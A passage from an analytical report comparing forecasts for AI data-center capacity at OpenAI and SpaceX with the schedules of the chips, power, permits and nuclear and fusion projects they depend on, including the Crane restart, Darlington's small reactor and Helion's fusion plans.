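and it reaches 10 GW when t = ln(10/1.9) / ln 3, or about 1.5 years, in the middle of 2027. Growth of 2.5 times a year would move the date to the autumn of 2027, and a doubling each year would move it to the spring of 2028. If the 10 GW is facility power, about 7 GW of IT power would do, and the tripling trend gets there by March 2027.

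Three data points make a thin trend, but the forecasts for 2026 agree with it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates of 5 to 6 GW for the end of this year, and the formula gives 5.7. OpenAI expects its own growth to slow. It told investors in April to expect "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which means growth of about 2.5 times a year if the figure is 12 GW at year's end. Its plan for 30 GW by 2030, reported by Quartz (2026), needs only about 36% a year after that. So the April announcement was premature, but OpenAI will probably have 10 GW running well before the end of 2029. (The goal covered only the United States, and the yearly totals may include capacity elsewhere.)

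### Stargate's changing list of sites

OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan in March 2026 to expand the Abilene data center from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, relaying a Bloomberg report, mentions financing problems, delays in getting power, revised demand forecasts at OpenAI, and a winter outage of several days that damaged relations with Crusoe. Sachin Katti of OpenAI said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW, so there was still demand for capacity at the site. OpenAI has also paused a project in Britain because of energy costs and abandoned one in Norway.

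SemiAnalysis expects Oracle's Stargate campus in New Mexico to get its first power only in 2029. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Oracle has issued a force majeure notice there, a contractual step that protects a company when outside events stop it from meeting its obligations. OpenAI had said that sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could together reach 1.5 GW by 2027. Epoch AI expects the Milam County site to reach 1.2 GW in late 2028. At Lordstown, it found cleared land but no large data center under construction, and a local ban on future ones.

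OpenAI has added far more capacity than it has dropped. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio with at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure, or about 8 GW of IT power. The owner, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, expects to bring the first 800 MW online in 2028 and to build until 2032, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Power for a project in Georgia will arrive in phases over the same years. Neither site will add capacity in 2027. Epoch AI expected only one of the seven older sites, Abilene, to be complete before late 2028, so most of a low double-digit total in 2027 would have to come from cloud companies and partly finished campuses.

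According to Bloomberg, Stargate has become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans. That makes a forecast like "Stargate by 2029" nearly impossible to score, because OpenAI can replace a late site with a new one and keep the name. OpenAI put its spending on computing at about $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). More capacity or higher prices could explain the increase.

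Candidates critical of data centers won in several states in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. By the next morning, OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to reset expectations for 2027, according to *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Two days later the finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that OpenAI would keep building. The company had announced no cuts or postponements when Radar Digital published *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) that week.

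### SpaceX's 13 gigawatts

Unlike his driverless-car dates, Musk's deadline for SpaceX, which has absorbed his AI company xAI, has stayed at the end of 2027, while the capacity he is aiming for has grown. In August 2026 he aimed "conservatively" to add 6 to 8 GW during 2027. On October 20 he told investors to expect 2.5 to 3 GW at the end of 2026 and another 10 GW in 2027, and said he "would be surprised" if the total fell short of 13 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). In August he had also spoken of 20 GW by the end of 2027, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*, but that figure was for power and cooling, and he did not promise enough chips to use it all.

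| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Made in | GW |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | August 2026 | about 10 |
| Musk | October 2026 | 13 |
| ARK Investment Management | October 2026 | under 8 |
| SemiAnalysis, updated | by November 2026 | about 13 |

*Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power* (Barrientos) gives an updated figure that depends on construction, electricity, permits, chip supply and installation all staying unusually favorable. The figure counts the power that sites could draw, which may be well above what the installed chips use. About 3.6 GW was under construction.

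SemiAnalysis bases its confidence on how fast SpaceX has built before, mainly at its Colossus sites around Memphis, Tennessee. The figures in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) differ from those given by Barrientos, who cites later SemiAnalysis estimates.

| Site | Capacity (MW) | Build time | MW per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, August account | 300 | 122 days | 2.5 |
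| Colossus 1, later account | about 150 | 122 days | 1.2 |
| Colossus 2, August account | 200 | six months | 1.1 |
| Colossus 2, later account | about 210 | 91 days | 2.3 |
| "MiniHard", projected in August | 450–500 | about five months | about 3 |

The lower number is easier to believe for Colossus 1. Epoch AI dates the start of work to April 24, 2024 and puts the site at 35 MW of IT power on August 11, day 109. Reaching 300 MW by day 122 would have meant installing nearly 90% of that capacity in 13 days. The site now has 340 MW, all of it rented to Anthropic since May 2026.

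To add 10 GW in 2027, SpaceX would have to bring about 27 MW online a day. At MiniHard's projected pace, the fastest in the table, that would take about nine projects running at once all year. This is conceivable if SpaceX can find the land, gas and electricians for nine sites, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say there are enough suitable sites. But they concede that building 10 GW in a year "will be a different story" from the projects so far. In 2025 the whole industry brought only about 60% as much online.

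Electricity is the weakest point. Barrientos reports that SpaceX has 89 gas turbines for Colossus 2 that could produce about 2.5 GW, but emissions rules limit their long-term output to about 1.24 GW. A planned grid connection would add 1.2 GW but still leave the site about 300 MW short. SpaceX expects to cover the gap with batteries and by varying the computing load.

Musk's first deadline is December 31, 2026. He said that two of the Colossus 2 buildings had 550,000 chips running on September 25. If they are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use a little over 2 kilowatts each with their servers, they draw about 1.2 GW, and Colossus 1 brings the total to about 1.5 GW. Epoch AI projected in August that Colossus 2 would grow to 1.5 GW of IT power. That would bring the two sites to about 1.9 GW, close to the 2 GW that SemiAnalysis expected for the end of the year. Musk could reach 2.5 GW by the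 deadline if he counts facility power, but that would be difficult if he counts only IT power.

The cost is uncertain too. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume about $50 billion per gigawatt, chips included, or $500 billion for the 10 GW. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, uses SpaceX's own numbers to estimate $225 billion or more in 2027. The difference affects whether SpaceX's new deployments can pay for themselves in under a year, as the company says they do. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion and rents for $30 billion to $50 billion a year, it takes 12 to 20 months to pay back before running costs, so the claim holds only if the cost is much nearer to Cape Fear's estimate.

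### Terafab

On the October call, Musk also said he expected volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028 at Terafab, a chip plant that SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Gibbons Creek, Texas. He called these target dates "very aggressive" and said they had "big error bars". A test chip from a smaller research plant in Austin is due around the second quarter of 2027. Intel joined the project in April 2026 and is contributing 14A, its newest manufacturing process.

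The record of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, suggests a later date. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached high-volume production there about three and a half years later, at the end of 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. Even if Terafab's construction had started when Intel joined, TSMC's pace would put volume production in late 2029. SpaceX and Tesla, by contrast, have never run a chip plant, and the 14A process is new. Musk's data center teams have beaten industry norms by wide margins, but laying out server halls in an existing factory is much simpler than tuning a chip process until most of the chips work.

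Musk thanked Terafab's suppliers for speeding up their deliveries, including ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. The claim that deliveries are faster comes from the buyer. According to unofficial reports, the first machine will arrive in mid-2027, but Tom's Hardware could not tell whether that was the accelerated date. Equipment makers have little spare capacity, so delivering to Terafab sooner may delay another customer's machine.

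Musk's plant is eventually meant to make enough chips each year to draw 1,000 GW of power. Gartner, a research firm, estimates that all the AI data centers in the world had a capacity of roughly 44 GW in late 2026. Musk wants his own plant because he expects a chip shortage. SemiAnalysis also expects one, forecasting that over the next few years companies will add data center space faster than factories can supply chips to fill it.

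### What suppliers brought forward

Memory is the clearest case of demand bringing forward a supplier's schedule. AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In November 2024 Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that owns the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had asked for the next generation, HBM4, six months early. SK Hynix was then planning deliveries in the second half of 2025, which a spokesperson said was faster than its first target. It sent samples to customers in March 2025. In October the company said that it would begin shipping in the fourth quarter, late in the planned period, and sell at full scale in 2026.

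TSMC's second Arizona plant shows that the apparent effect of AI demand on a schedule depends on which earlier date is used for comparison. In December 2022 the company planned to begin production there in 2026. It pushed the date back to 2027 or 2028, and then settled on 2028. In January 2026 it cited strong customer demand and moved production up to the second half of 2027. Demand for AI chips has therefore shortened the schedule by some months relative to the 2028 target, but the plant is still about a year behind the original plan. It won't be clear until 2027 whether the new date holds.

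Nvidia used to introduce a new chip design about every two years, but in 2024 Huang said that it would do so every year. The first chip on that schedule, Blackwell, had a manufacturing flaw that spoiled too many chips, and fixing it delayed the main production increase by about three months. When OpenAI and Nvidia announced a 10 GW partnership in September 2025, they aimed to have the first phase running on the next generation, Vera Rubin, in the second half of 2026. Musk plans a training cluster of 440,000 Rubin chips for the end of June 2027.

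A yearly schedule for new chips does not by itself put more computing power into use. Data center operators also need a building, a power supply and enough memory ready when the chips arrive, and those are on slower schedules.

### Power, permits and planning

Google plans its computing capacity 24 to 48 months ahead, so a site it decided on today would open between late 2028 and late 2030. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. High rents in 2026 can speed up projects already under way, but for most builders they do not create new capacity for 2027.

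As demand has grown, the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia has risen from two years to as many as seven, Cleanview reports. Stargate's developers tried to avoid the queue by generating their own power, but so did others, and lead times for the most efficient gas turbines stretched to as much as seven years. Turbine manufacturers remembered a gas boom that collapsed in the early 2000s, so they raised prices instead of greatly expanding production. Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines for Abilene, and its chief executive has said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. A building shell without a power plant costs $9 billion to $11 billion.

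The extra money let Crusoe get the first two Abilene buildings running within a year, faster than any others Cleanview has measured, but the next two fell behind. A campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic passed 1 GW on ordinary grid power in March 2026, before any Stargate site. Some companies are now looking to nuclear plants for electricity, mostly for later years.

Permits are a smaller obstacle than the election coverage suggested. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts how much of the capacity that developers have announced for the United States will be built:

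| Years | Announced (GW) | Forecast (GW) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 109 | 72 | 66% |
| 2029–30 | 191 | 49 | 26% |

The forecast may still be too high. It implies about 36 GW a year in 2027 and 2028, many times what Axios reported for 2025, though the 2025 figure covers fewer sites, which must explain part of the gap.

Rystad Energy, a research firm, finds that slow construction pushes nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28 past its planned year. In Texas, the environmental regulator stopped issuing data center permits in September and resumed reviews on November 17. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from January 19, 2027. Rystad estimates that a pause until September would delay about 3 GW, and that another year of pauses would delay more than 10 GW. Brad Gerstner, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, said on election night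 that 25% to 35% of next year's US construction could be at risk. By Rystad's figures that is 9 to 13 GW, close to its estimate for the longer pause.

Rystad expects the cost of reserving grid capacity to have a more lasting effect. From January, new contracts in Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a 1 GW campus. Established cloud companies can afford this, but speculative developers with little more than an option on some land probably can't, so the rule should eliminate many announced projects that would never have been built.

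### The risk of overbuilding

Companies have not yet overbuilt data centers, meaning built more than customers will rent at a price that repays their cost. Musk said in October that SpaceX had tried to free some of its own chips by moving work to other providers, but found none of five kinds of chip available, including the old H100s, Asianet Newsable reported. The risk of overbuilding is in capacity due in 2028 or later, which builders are committing money to now.

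The contracts differ greatly in how much protection they give. Anthropic and Google can cancel their rentals from SpaceX with 90 days' notice, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who count such terms as an advantage for customers. SpaceX, however, could lose a large part of its rental income in a single quarter. OpenAI's Ohio lease runs for 20 years, but Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 GW of it and would reportedly pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI left and SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss. Because Nvidia also expects to sell the chips for that campus, its guarantee makes the order weaker evidence of independent demand.

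OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, which in each year was about $10 billion per gigawatt of computing it had at year-end. Friar takes the parallel growth of revenue and computing as a sign that more computing would have brought in more revenue, though rising revenue also pays for more computing. SemiAnalysis estimates that a gigawatt used to sell API access to the best models can bring in over $100 billion a year. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI also uses its chips for research and for the large majority of ChatGPT users who pay nothing. But a company earning $10 billion per gigawatt could not pay SpaceX $30 billion or more to rent one. Rents that high will last only while there are enough paying customers to fill the extra machines.

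Funding is also getting tighter. According to a June analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data center capacity may materialize in the near term. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week, worries that AI companies could be left with "too many chips and not enough operable server farms". SemiAnalysis forecasts the opposite, that data centers will be short of chips. The two shortages could easily coexist, for example if a developer in Texas is waiting for chips while a cloud company is storing its own because a substation is late.

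AI shares led a fall that wiped about $2.5 trillion off the US stock market on November 5, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors seem to have had two opposite fears. The November 5 drop followed the election and reflected worry that politicians would slow construction. In the weeks before, investors had been selling the bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, because of its debts and rising interest rates. The worry about debt bears more directly on when projects open. Builders that spend more than their operations bring in depend on lenders and shareholders for the rest, and a project that could have opened in 2028 may be delayed because nobody will finance it on the old terms.

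## Nuclear power for data centers: restarts, small reactors and fusion

Because electricity is scarce, technology companies have backed nuclear projects that range from reopening a 1970s reactor to building a type of fusion plant that nobody has yet made work. They usually sign a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy a plant's output for many years, which helps the owner raise money. The electricity generally goes into the public grid, not straight to a data center. The projects have similar customers but differ greatly in how much of the engineering is new, so comparing them helps to show how far demand can shorten a schedule.

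### Restarting closed reactors

In 2024 Constellation Energy announced it would restart Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had closed in 2019 because it cost too much to run. (The partial meltdown of 1979 happened in Unit 2.) Microsoft had agreed to buy the power for 20 years. Constellation renamed the 835 MW reactor the Crane Clean Energy Center and planned to restart it in 2028. In June 2025 it said the plant could restart as early as 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Crane Clean Energy Centre on track for ahead-of-schedule restart*.

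Constellation's *Central Pennsylvania Rallies in Support of the Crane Clean Energy Center* (2025) gave several reasons for the earlier date. PJM, which runs the grid in Pennsylvania and neighboring states, had approved an early request to connect after Governor Josh Shapiro wrote in support. Hiring, operator training and equipment purchases were also well along. Three months later Constellation credited the grid approval with letting it move the restart to 2027. Microsoft's contract made the restart worth paying for, but the year gained seems to have come mainly from an earlier place in the connection queue.

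The new date came into doubt in March 2026, when Reuters reported on a PJM analysis suggesting that the plant might have to wait until 2031 for its grid connection. Constellation's chief executive, Joseph Dominguez, told investors that 2027 was still the target, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026). The two dates seem to describe different milestones. PJM had agreed to reconnect the plant from 2027, but found that the transmission upgrades needed to carry all of its power safely could take until after 2030. The reactor could therefore restart on time but have to limit its output until the upgrades are finished.

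To get around the upgrades, Constellation asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, to let it transfer 760 MW of grid rights to Crane from two old oil- and gas-fired units near Philadelphia. Constellation's own analysis found that the transfer would let Crane deliver its full output as early as 2027. PJM (2026) told the commission that it had not seen or reviewed those findings. FERC approved the transfer on June 1, saying that it could make Crane "fully operational before December 31, 2030", according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). Under that wording, full output could still come three years after the restart.

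Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* reported that by August 2026 Dominguez expected the restart in the second half of 2027. The first of three new transformers, a 262-tonne unit from South Korea, arrived that month. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its environmental review in September and found no significant impact, but it still has to approve the loading of fuel. The National's *Microsoft-backed Three Mile Island reboot meets data centre backlash* (2026) reported that a local group, Three Mile Island Alert, is fighting the restart and objects to the $1 billion federal loan behind it. If Dominguez's date holds, Crane will restart between a few days and eighteen months early, depending on when in 2028 Constellation originally planned the restart.

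Two other American reactors are being restarted, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*. Palisades, in Michigan, whose decommissioning had already begun, was loading fuel in August 2026 and should produce about 800 MW from around March 2027. Duane Arnold, in Iowa, should follow with 615 MW in 2029 under a contract with Google. All three plants closed because other sources of power were cheaper, so higher prices can justify restarting them. But together they will supply only 2.25 GW, less than a quarter of the power capacity planned for OpenAI's Ohio campus, and few other closed reactors are intact enough to restart.

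### Upgrades at working reactors

Owners can also get more power from running reactors by fitting better turbines, steam generators and controls, which the industry calls an uprate. On October 6, 2026, Google and Constellation announced a 20-year agreement to support 890 MW of uprates at 11 reactors. The first should be ready by 2028 and the last before the end of 2032, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B*. Shortly before, Amazon had agreed to buy 690 MW from Constellation for 20 years, in a deal that supports a 190 MW expansion of the Calvert Cliffs plant between 2030 and 2032, according to Asianet Newsable's *Constellation Energy Raises 2026 Earnings Outlook After Q3 Beat* (2026).

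These deals add less power than their headline sizes suggest. Google also agreed to buy 2,700 MW from existing Constellation plants, which adds no capacity. About a quarter of the capacity in the two companies' agreements is new (1,080 of 4,280 MW). The rest may still matter if it keeps old plants from closing, but it does not get any new plant built sooner.

Krishnan (2026), in *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid*, reports that uprates avoid the long schedules and connection delays of new reactors. The early uprates do, but the last megawatts in Google's deal will arrive up to six years after signing. Each uprate also needs NRC approval. The US government wants 5 GW of extra nuclear capacity by 2029, and in October it offered the power company Vistra a conditional loan of up to $4.2 billion for uprates at three plants. But NRC planning lists show Vistra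 applying for its uprates between 2029 and 2032, too late to help meet that goal.

Google and Amazon had also announced deals for small reactors in October 2024. Google's partner, Kairos Power, aimed to have its first reactor running by 2030, and Amazon and its partner X-energy aimed for more than 5 GW by 2039.

### Darlington's small reactor

The most advanced small-reactor project in North America is in Ontario, where the provincial utility, Ontario Power Generation (OPG), is building the first of four 300 MW units beside its Darlington nuclear station. Small modular reactors are meant to be cheap because factories can make many of their parts and builders can repeat the same design. Darlington's reactor, GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300, uses ordinary water as its coolant and fuel that is already licensed, and its design borrows from a larger reactor that the NRC has certified. But nobody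 has finished building a BWRX-300 yet.

In late 2021 OPG said the reactor could be finished as early as 2028. Site preparation began in autumn 2022, and the construction license came in April 2025. By then the target for commercial operation was October 2030, and the budget for the first unit was C$7.7 billion, including systems that all four units will share. On November 10, 2026 OPG said it expected to miss both the date and the budget. It gave no new date or budget and said a full reassessment would take until about mid-2027, according to World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026). The new delay will add to the earlier one of 22 to 33 months, when the target moved from 2028 to October 2030.

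OPG attributed the latest delay to GE Vernova Hitachi's unfinished engineering, which had held up construction and suppliers. GE Vernova Hitachi replied that procurement, construction, inflation and geopolitical risk had all contributed. Keefer (2026), in *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR Is Behind Schedule*, infers that builders have been working ahead of the detailed design and then losing time to rework, and says several senior engineers left at a critical stage. The physical work has not obviously gone badly. In April crews lowered the base of the reactor building into a 35-meter-deep shaft, and OPG already has the reactor vessel on order or in hand. Extra money would not quickly produce more engineers who know the unfinished design.

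Demand may even be slowing the first unit. Keefer describes GE Vernova Hitachi's engineers as stretched across a growing list of projects. One is in Tennessee, where the NRC approved construction of the same type of reactor on September 29, 2026. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that a developer has started the application process for another in Texas. Those orders improve the odds that a second and third reactor will get built, and a standard design only makes economic sense with repeat orders. In the meantime, the new projects need the same engineers who have to finish the first.

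OPG's other big nuclear project shows how much newness matters. OPG refurbished the four existing reactors at Darlington, and OPG (2026) reported that the last returned to service in March 2026, with the project ahead of schedule and under its C$12.8 billion budget. The owner and site were the same as for the small reactor, but the refurbishment was a series of four similar jobs on machines that OPG had run for decades. A forecaster who used the refurbishment as the reference class for the small reactor would have predicted an early finish.

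Costs also rise steeply as projects become more novel. The table gives each project's cost in US dollars per kilowatt of capacity, with a gas plant for comparison. The Darlington figure comes from Asianet Newsable and excludes the shared systems and the overrun, which OPG has not yet estimated.

| Project | Construction cost | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Crane restart | $1.6 billion for 835 MW | about $1,900 |
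| New gas plant | varies | about $2,500 |
| Google-backed uprates | over $4.3 billion for 890 MW | over $4,800 |
| Darlington's first small reactor | about $4.3 billion for 300 MW | over $14,000 |

The delay has not put off other buyers. Eurasia Review's *Ontario Agreements Support European SMR Roll-Outs* reported that in December a new OPG subsidiary won the job of operating 14 reactors of this design planned for Britain, the first due in 2034. It also agreed to support up to 24 in Poland, where the developer wants at least two by 2035. The subsidiary's partners want the experience it will bring from Darlington, so their dates depend on a reactor that currently has no completion date. In May 2026, the law firm Foley's *AI, Energy, and the Future of Data Centers* estimated that small reactors were 8 to 10 years from commercial use, which would mean 2034 to 2036, later than most data center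 developers plan.

### Net electricity

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, such as heavy forms of hydrogen, at temperatures of around 100 million degrees Celsius or more. Physicists have done this in laboratories for decades, but a power company needs a plant that produces net electricity, meaning that it generates more electricity than all of its equipment consumes.

News reports often confuse this with energy gain in the fuel. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a US government laser laboratory, got 3.15 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy out of a target, more than the laser light had delivered to it. But the lasers had consumed about 422 MJ of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). The fusion energy was less than 1% of that, and a steam turbine would have turned less than half of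 it into electricity.

Helion, a startup in Everett, Washington, wants to reduce the fusion energy its machine needs for net electricity by recovering most of the energy it puts in. The machine discharges capacitors through magnets to create two rings of plasma, a gas of charged particles, which their own magnetic fields help hold together. The magnets fire the rings at each other at a million miles an hour. A stronger field then squeezes the merged plasma until the nuclei fuse. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the field and induces a current that recharges the capacitors without a steam turbine, much as regenerative braking recharges an electric car.

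A simplified calculation shows why recovery matters so much. Suppose the capacitors put out one unit of energy per pulse, fusion adds Q units, and the machine returns a fraction η of the total to the capacitors. It makes net electricity when

η(1 + Q) > 1, or Q > 1/η − 1.

| Share of energy recovered (η) | Fusion energy needed, as a share of the input (Q) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 85% | 18% |
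| 40%, roughly a steam turbine | 150% |

Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* uses the 95% figure and cites the physicists Sam Wurzel and Scott Hsu for the point that a machine can then make net electricity while producing less fusion energy than it used for heating. The algebra is sound, but physicists disagree about whether a real plasma gives back that much of its energy.

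### Helion's dates

Helion's forecasts go back more than a decade. SNS's *Profile on* (2025) reprints a Reddit user's list of the early ones, compiled mostly from press reports, so the wording may not always be Helion's. The last row comes from Helion (2021).

| Reported in | Claim | Remaining time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Net energy gain "in the next three years" | 3 |
| Aug 2015 | Net energy gain within 24 months | 2 |
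| Jan 2016 | Net energy output within a couple of years | about 2 |
| Oct 2018 | Break-even in less than three years | under 3 |
| Nov 2021 | Net electricity from the Polaris prototype in 2024 | about 3 |

Each target was two to three years away when it was given, which makes this a rolling deadline like Musk's, though a looser one because the milestones differ slightly. In 2014 Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, added the condition "if our physics holds", which does not appear in the later reports. All of these dates came before the surge in demand for AI computing.

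Helion set its 2024 target for net electricity in 2021, alongside a $500 million funding round led by Sam Altman, an investor since 2015. Another $1.7 billion was available if the company met performance milestones. Polaris, the seventh prototype, was supposed to meet the 2024 target but began operating only late that year. In February 2026 Helion announced that Polaris had become the first privately funded fusion machine to run on deuterium and tritium, the easiest fuel to fuse, and that its plasma had passed 150 million degrees.

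By then Helion was changing the goal. It now wants Polaris to "demonstrate electricity from fusion", meaning that some of the energy returned to the capacitors came from fusion. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* explains that the term "net" did not fit the prototype's commercial goals and was less clear than intended. The new goal is much easier to reach. If Polaris put 50 MJ into a pulse and got 45 MJ back, with only 0.1 MJ of it from fusion, it would meet the new goal but fall 5 MJ short of the old one.

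Even that would take care to check. Helion plans to measure the voltage on each section of the capacitor bank before and after a pulse. A capacitor's energy is proportional to the square of its voltage, so gaining 0.1 MJ on 50 MJ would raise the voltage by only 0.1%. The company must also show that the gain did not come from ordinary magnetic recovery, so an outside review of the data would make the result far more convincing.

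Helion's first commercial plant, Orion, is under construction in Malaga, Washington. In 2023 the company agreed to supply Microsoft with at least 50 MW from it by 2028, with Constellation, Crane's owner, handling the sale. Realtid reported that the contract is binding and that Helion faces financial penalties if it is late. In the summer of 2025 Helion said it was on track. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had removed from its website the prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028, and promised instead that the plant would "begin initial operations" in 2028.

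Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, said at a conference in Boston that "in no universe" would Orion reach its full 50 MW in 2028. Neuhauser reports that full power won't come before 2029 or 2030. Helion had always allowed for a ramp-up period before the 50 MW, so reaching full power late is a smaller retreat than it sounds. The change from producing electricity to "initial operations" matters more, because Helion has not defined the phrase. According to Siebens, the Microsoft contract requires the plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether that includes supplying any electricity, so a plant that consumed more than it produced might still comply.

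Kirtley has kept to the older wording. In February 2026 he told Power Magazine that Helion was focused on getting reliable power onto the grid by 2028, and in October the company was still aiming to supply Microsoft by then. Helion calls Polaris its final prototype and is using the results to design Orion, which it is building at the same time. The overlap saves years if Polaris works as hoped, but otherwise Helion will have to redesign a partly built plant.

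### The dispute over Helion's physics

Two plasma physicists published papers in 2026 that bear on whether any of these dates is realistic. Timothée Nicolas, in France, calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he said he is on the pessimistic side about any company's reactor producing electricity.

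Karl Lackner, in Germany, questioned a narrower assumption, that the fuel's ions can stay much hotter than its electrons. The ions fuse, while the electrons mostly absorb energy and radiate it away as X-rays, especially when they are hot. Keeping the electrons cooler would reduce this loss and let more of the magnets' pressure go toward fusion. But collisions pass heat from ions to electrons, and Lackner concluded that the temperature gap probably won't last in a power plant. This is a bigger problem for Helion's planned fuel of deuterium and helium-3, because it needs higher temperatures than deuterium and tritium.

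Helion argues, in response to Lackner, that its machine can produce fusion and recover the energy before the hot ions cool. Its researchers had made a similar case in a 2025 conference abstract, *Fundamental theory of sub-ignition heating mechanisms in thermonuclear field reversed configuration systems*, which describes the ions and electrons staying at different temperatures during rapid compression. To Nicolas, Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy far more efficiently than historical estimates suggest. In a post on an enthusiasts' forum, *Response to Lackner et. al. 2026 critique of Kirtley 2023*, a defender of the company complains that Lackner leaves out this recovery. The post is a weak source, but energy recovery is the real disagreement. Better recovery lowers the amount of fusion that Helion needs, but it can't recapture energy that the electrons have already radiated.

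A remark by Kirtley suggests that the margin could be thin. He has said that today's power electronics lose 5% to 10% of the electricity passing through them, and that halving the loss could double a fusion system's output, according to UA.News' *Helion receives $175M for semiconductors and $50M in investment*. In the simplified calculation above, if fusion adds about 18% to the input energy, halving a 10% loss doubles the surplus from 6% of the input to 12%. A 15% loss would leave almost no surplus.

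Helion's announced results do not settle the dispute. Neither critic mainly disputes that the plasma can reach 150 million degrees, and tests with deuterium and tritium provide little evidence about helium-3. Alan Hoffman, a pioneer of this type of plasma, reviewed the latest data and said in a statement released by Helion that he continued to see the technology scaling. His opinion deserves some weight, but the figures that would persuade other physicists are the fusion energy and recovered energy per pulse, and Helion generally shares much less about its research than its competitors do.

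### Other dates for fusion

Most other fusion companies give later dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spinoff from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, plans a plant in Virginia that would deliver about 400 MW in the early 2030s. In a survey by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, about 71% of companies expected to supply commercial power to the grid in the 2030s.

| Source | Milestone | Date |
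|---|---|---|
| Helion | Orion's initial operations | 2028 |
| Helion | Orion at 50 MW | 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
| Commonwealth Fusion | 400 MW plant | early 2030s |
| Industry survey, 71% of companies | Commercial power on the grid | 2030s |
| Foley | Fusion power for data centers | 2035–2040 |
| Steven Cowley | Pilot plant with net electricity | late 2030s |
| Steven Cowley | Commercial reactor | around 2050 |

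Cowley directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. He is "confident" about the pilot plant, and most of his disagreement with the startups concerns what happens next. He expects the early plants to be demonstrations that need about ten years of testing. A company that sold a little electricity from such a plant could call it commercial, so the startups' dates and his could both be met while customers waited until mid-century for reliable fusion power. (Cowley has interests too, since a long public research program is what laboratories like his do.)

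Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of the international fusion project ITER, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but in bursts that may last no more than 20 seconds. According to TechSpot, he told the Financial Times that nobody could sell power like that. His objection is serious for Commonwealth Fusion, whose plant would have to run for long periods. It applies less directly to Helion, whose machine is designed to work in short pulses and would vary its output by changing how often it fires. Helion's difficulty is firing often enough. With a surplus of 6% per pulse and a 50 MJ capacitor bank like the one in Polaris, a plant would need to fire about 17 times a second to deliver 50 MW.

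Fuel and materials could delay either design. Tritium is rare, and researchers have bred it only under laboratory conditions. Helion plans to make its own helium-3, which is also rare. Heat and radiation damage the chamber around the plasma, and Mohamed Abdou, a professor emeritus at the University of California, Los Angeles, has warned that a failure there could shut a plant for months. Large fusion projects also take a long time. ITER broke ground in 2007 and should start operating in 2034, at a cost of about $22 billion, according to New Atlas' *Helion has $1 billion and 3 years to figure out fusion-powered energy*.

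### What the fusion money bought

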